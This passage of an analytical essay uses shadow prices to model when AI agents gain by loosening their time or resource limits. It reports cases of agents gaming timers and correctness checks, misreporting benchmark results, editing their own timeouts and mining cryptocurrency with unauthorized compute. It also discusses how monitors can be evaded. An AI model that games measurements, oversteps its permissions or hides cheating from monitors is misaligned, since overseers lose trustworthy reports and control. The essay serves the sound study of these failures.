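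An agent with 20 calls has more chances to break a rule than one with 6, which could hide an effect of scarcity or create a false one. Counting violations both per run and per call would help separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of having more chances. The instructions should say that an honest report of unfinished work is acceptable, and every group should receive the same number of messages. Researchers should measure what the agent does, because the coding tasks showed how little its stated intentions can reveal.

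Such a test needs many runs if violations are rare. If violations normally occur in 1.3 percent of runs, as in the engineering tasks, researchers would need about 1,800 independent runs at each limit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Cole and colleagues had 624 runs at each shorter limit, across all six models.

The prediction tasks of Prasad and colleagues would be a more practical starting point, because the two with a leak can still be solved honestly and agents already take the shortcut often. Detecting a rise in that rate from 57 to 67 percent would require only about 370 runs at each time limit. A shorter limit could raise the rate by leaving less time to build an honest model, or lower it by leaving less time to find the leak.

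## When the agent can change its own limit

An agent that runs code or handles money may be able to loosen the limits its designer set, which have been treated as fixed so far. It may be able to extend its deadline, obtain more computing power or change how a program measures its resource use. The shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable objective rises with the budget, so it also indicates how much the agent could gain by loosening its limits.

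### What a looser limit is worth

Suppose an agent can raise its budget from b to b + Δ at a cost of k to its objective, whether in effort, fees or the risk of a penalty. If V(b) is the best value it can achieve with budget b, it gains

V(b + Δ) − V(b) − k ≈ λΔ − k.

Here λ is the shadow price, and the approximation holds for small Δ. The ten-hour agent has a λ of 3, so two more hours are worth 6 to it, and it gains if it gives up less than 6 to get them. If arranging the extension takes half an hour, it gives up 1.5.

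Tightening a limit usually strengthens this incentive. The agent with the objective 3 ln x + 2 ln y has a shadow price of 5/b, so halving its budget b doubles the value of a little more time.

| Budget in hours | Shadow price | Forecast gain from ten more hours | Actual gain from ten more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 25 | 9.0 |

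The forecasts are too high because each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If the two-hour agent had to give up 12 to get ten more hours, following the formula would lead it to make the trade, for a net loss of 3.

When the limit is slack, λ is zero and a small increase is worth nothing. In a convex problem, a large increase is also worth nothing, because V never gets steeper as the budget grows. In other problems, the agent can still have a reason to tamper with a slack limit. Suppose an agent has ten hours and is choosing between an eight-hour job worth 30 and a twenty-hour job worth 50. An unfinished job is worth nothing, so the agent does the smaller job and has two hours to spare. λ is therefore zero, but ten more hours would raise the agent's best total from 30 to 50. Designers should compare the values of all the budgets an agent could realistically reach to find out whether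 it has a reason to tamper.

### Do most goals favor acquiring resources?

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources, since energy, computing power and money help with nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In terms of shadow prices, the claim is that under almost every objective, some general-purpose resource has a positive shadow price.

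That is plausible for an objective that can always rise further, but less so for Drexler's bounded tasks. These tasks need less than a reasonable budget allows, and extra certainty of success has only limited value, as with the target of 15 widgets.

A resource can also be useful without being worth pursuing. The gain λΔ has to exceed k, which includes the effects of other people's responses. A weak agent may do better by asking for an extension than by taking one. The argument is more worrying for an agent so capable that tampering has little downside for it.

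Even if most possible goals favor acquiring resources, we can't infer from that how often training will produce an agent with such a goal. A trained model also may not consistently maximize anything. In that case, the formula describes what would serve some objective, but it doesn't predict what the model will do.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

An agent's incentive to change its limit predicts its behavior only if the agent can change the limit, represents that it can, and has nothing in its objective or training that outweighs the gain. A well-known case from 2024 shows how much the prediction depends on these conditions.

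The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system that uses language models to propose ideas in machine learning, edit and run experiment code, and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper describing the system, reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such stories whose authors include two of the system's developers, reports that one edit changed the limit from two hours to four.

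A four-hour experiment would finish if the agent either doubled the limit or halved the running time. Raising the limit is much easier than making the code twice as fast, so an agent that cares only about finishing should raise the limit.

However, the case is weak evidence that the system defied a rule. The released instructions do not mention the time limit, although the original ones may have. The published image of the edit seems to show experiment code, which the system was supposed to modify, and the system described the timeout in its notes as a problem to fix. The developers' accounts of how well they had contained the system differ, since the 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing" and the later account describes a controlled sandbox.

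Two other incidents in the 2024 paper look more like mistakes than attempts to gain resources. In one run, the system saved a copy of its model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In another, its code kept relaunching itself until someone stopped it.

### Can agents alter their limits, and do they know it?

Whether an agent can change a limit is mainly an engineering question. After these incidents, the developers recommended running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and a storage cap.

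Removing an option can work well if designers know the option exists. Dharna and colleagues describe a program trained to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The strain did not reduce the program's reward. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team retrained the program without access to those coils.

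The fusion program also shows that an agent doesn't have to understand a limit to exceed it. The program had no information about which coils engineers considered safe. Training reinforced the strategy because it earned reward, and could reinforce loosening a time limit in the same way. An agent needs to represent the limit only when it finds the opportunity by planning.

Language models have an uneven grasp of time. The Claude models that Cole and colleagues tested adjusted their work to the stated limit. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite research in which models made large errors predicting how long they would run, and a test in which agents misjudged when to refresh old information even when they had timestamps. These weaknesses offer little protection here, because an agent that reads a timeout message and sees the limit in an editable file can change it without any sense of how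 long two hours is.

### When the clock is the target

An agent that is penalized for each hour it uses has no limit to extend, but it can gain by appearing to have used less time. If the penalty is 3 per hour, each hour it hides reduces the total penalty by 3. A program that gets a higher score for running faster has the same incentive.

Suppose a job takes 100 milliseconds. Better code might cut this to 50, a real twofold speedup. If the agent instead moves 95 milliseconds of the work outside the timed section, the job appears to run twenty times as fast, but the user still waits 100 milliseconds.

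Something close to this happened in 2026, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, Claude had to speed up the training of a language model. In some attempts, it moved the relevant computation outside the timed section, so that only a lookup remained inside. Anthropic left the attempts it flagged out of the final scores.

The same model exploited random variation in a timer. After a user asked it to optimize some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. That measurement was about two standard deviations below normal. If the variation followed a bell curve, 160 runs of the same code would produce about four results at least that low by chance.

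A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described a test that asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for graphics processors. o3's program returned an answer that the scoring system had already calculated and stopped the system from measuring the program's real running time, so it seemed to run almost instantly.

Other agents asked for faster code have evaded the correctness check instead of the timer. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent that writes programs for graphics processors, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that an outside user found some of the results were bogus, because the agent had discovered a flaw that let it avoid the correctness check. The company apologized and strengthened its tests, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×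 Performance Gains*.

Such shortcuts recur in tests of this kind of programming. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several common ones, including programs that pass without doing any of the requested work. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes a benchmark in which models must speed up real software. For some models, up to 30 percent of attempts gamed the test in ways that correctness checks did not catch.

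These cases show that agents exploit the way time is measured when speed determines their score. None of the tests varied a time limit, so they don't show how the rate of tampering changes as the limit tightens.

### Does anything count against tampering?

An agent with a reason to loosen its limit may still refrain because it has learned to respect its users' intentions. METR's results suggest that this restraint can be weak. After o3 planned to defeat the timer, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times.

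METR then varied the instructions for another speed task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

One possible explanation is that the model misunderstood the task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* reran the task ten times, and an AI judge flagged all ten runs. It named a misunderstanding as the suspected cause and set out to test clearer instructions. But a misunderstanding would not explain why o3 recognized that its plan to defeat the timer went against the user's intention.

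METR found that o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program in those tasks. The research tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in different software, so METR could not isolate the cause.

Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. On rare occasions, people did not start the clock on time.

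A penalty can add to k. Suppose two extra hours are worth 6 to an agent, and the designer subtracts 20 whenever a monitor catches it tampering. The agent then expects to lose by tampering if the monitor catches more than 30 percent of attempts. This works only if the agent still has 20 to lose, and an agent near the end of a budget may have less. METR also warns that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can train a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them, though it considers this harder.

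### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, misused real computing power during training. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

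Neither action was part of the team's tasks or needed to complete them. That makes this a stronger case of unauthorized behavior than the edited time limit, but it fits the formula λΔ − k poorly. Mining took computing power away from training, and the agent did not need the proceeds for its tasks. The paper calls such behavior "instrumental side effects" of training, but it is unclear how mining could have raised the agent's reward. The case therefore shows that an agent in training can cross a boundary its developers relied on, but not that a binding limit led it to do so.

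### Several agents under one rule

The formula also leaves out how other agents respond. Caputo (2007), in *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*, considers two firms that compete in the same market under a joint limit on pollution. Each firm's multiplier equals its extra profit from a slightly looser limit only if its rival's behavior stays the same. But the rival also changes its output when the limit loosens, and the multiplier doesn't include how that change affects the firm's profit.

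In a simpler example, one rule caps each of two trading agents at b units of sales. Units cost nothing to produce, and the market price is 12 minus the total number sold. Without a cap, each agent would sell 4 units. If b is 3.5, the cap binds, the price is 5 and each agent earns 17.5. With the rival's sales fixed, an agent's multiplier is 12 − 2(3.5) − 3.5 = 1.5, so the agent would gain from a looser cap. But loosening the rule lets both agents sell more, which lowers the price. Each agent then earns b(12 − 2b), which falls at a rate of 2 per unit of b at b = 3.5. The multiplier therefore has the wrong sign for predicting how loosening the rule would change either agent's profit.

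The multiplier still describes an agent's incentive to raise its own cap. If one agent secretly raises its cap to 4 while the other stays at 3.5, it earns 18 instead of 17.5, and the other earns 15.75. If both raise their caps to 4, each earns 16. Each agent does better by raising its cap whatever the other does, so both may tamper with the limit even though both would earn more by keeping it.
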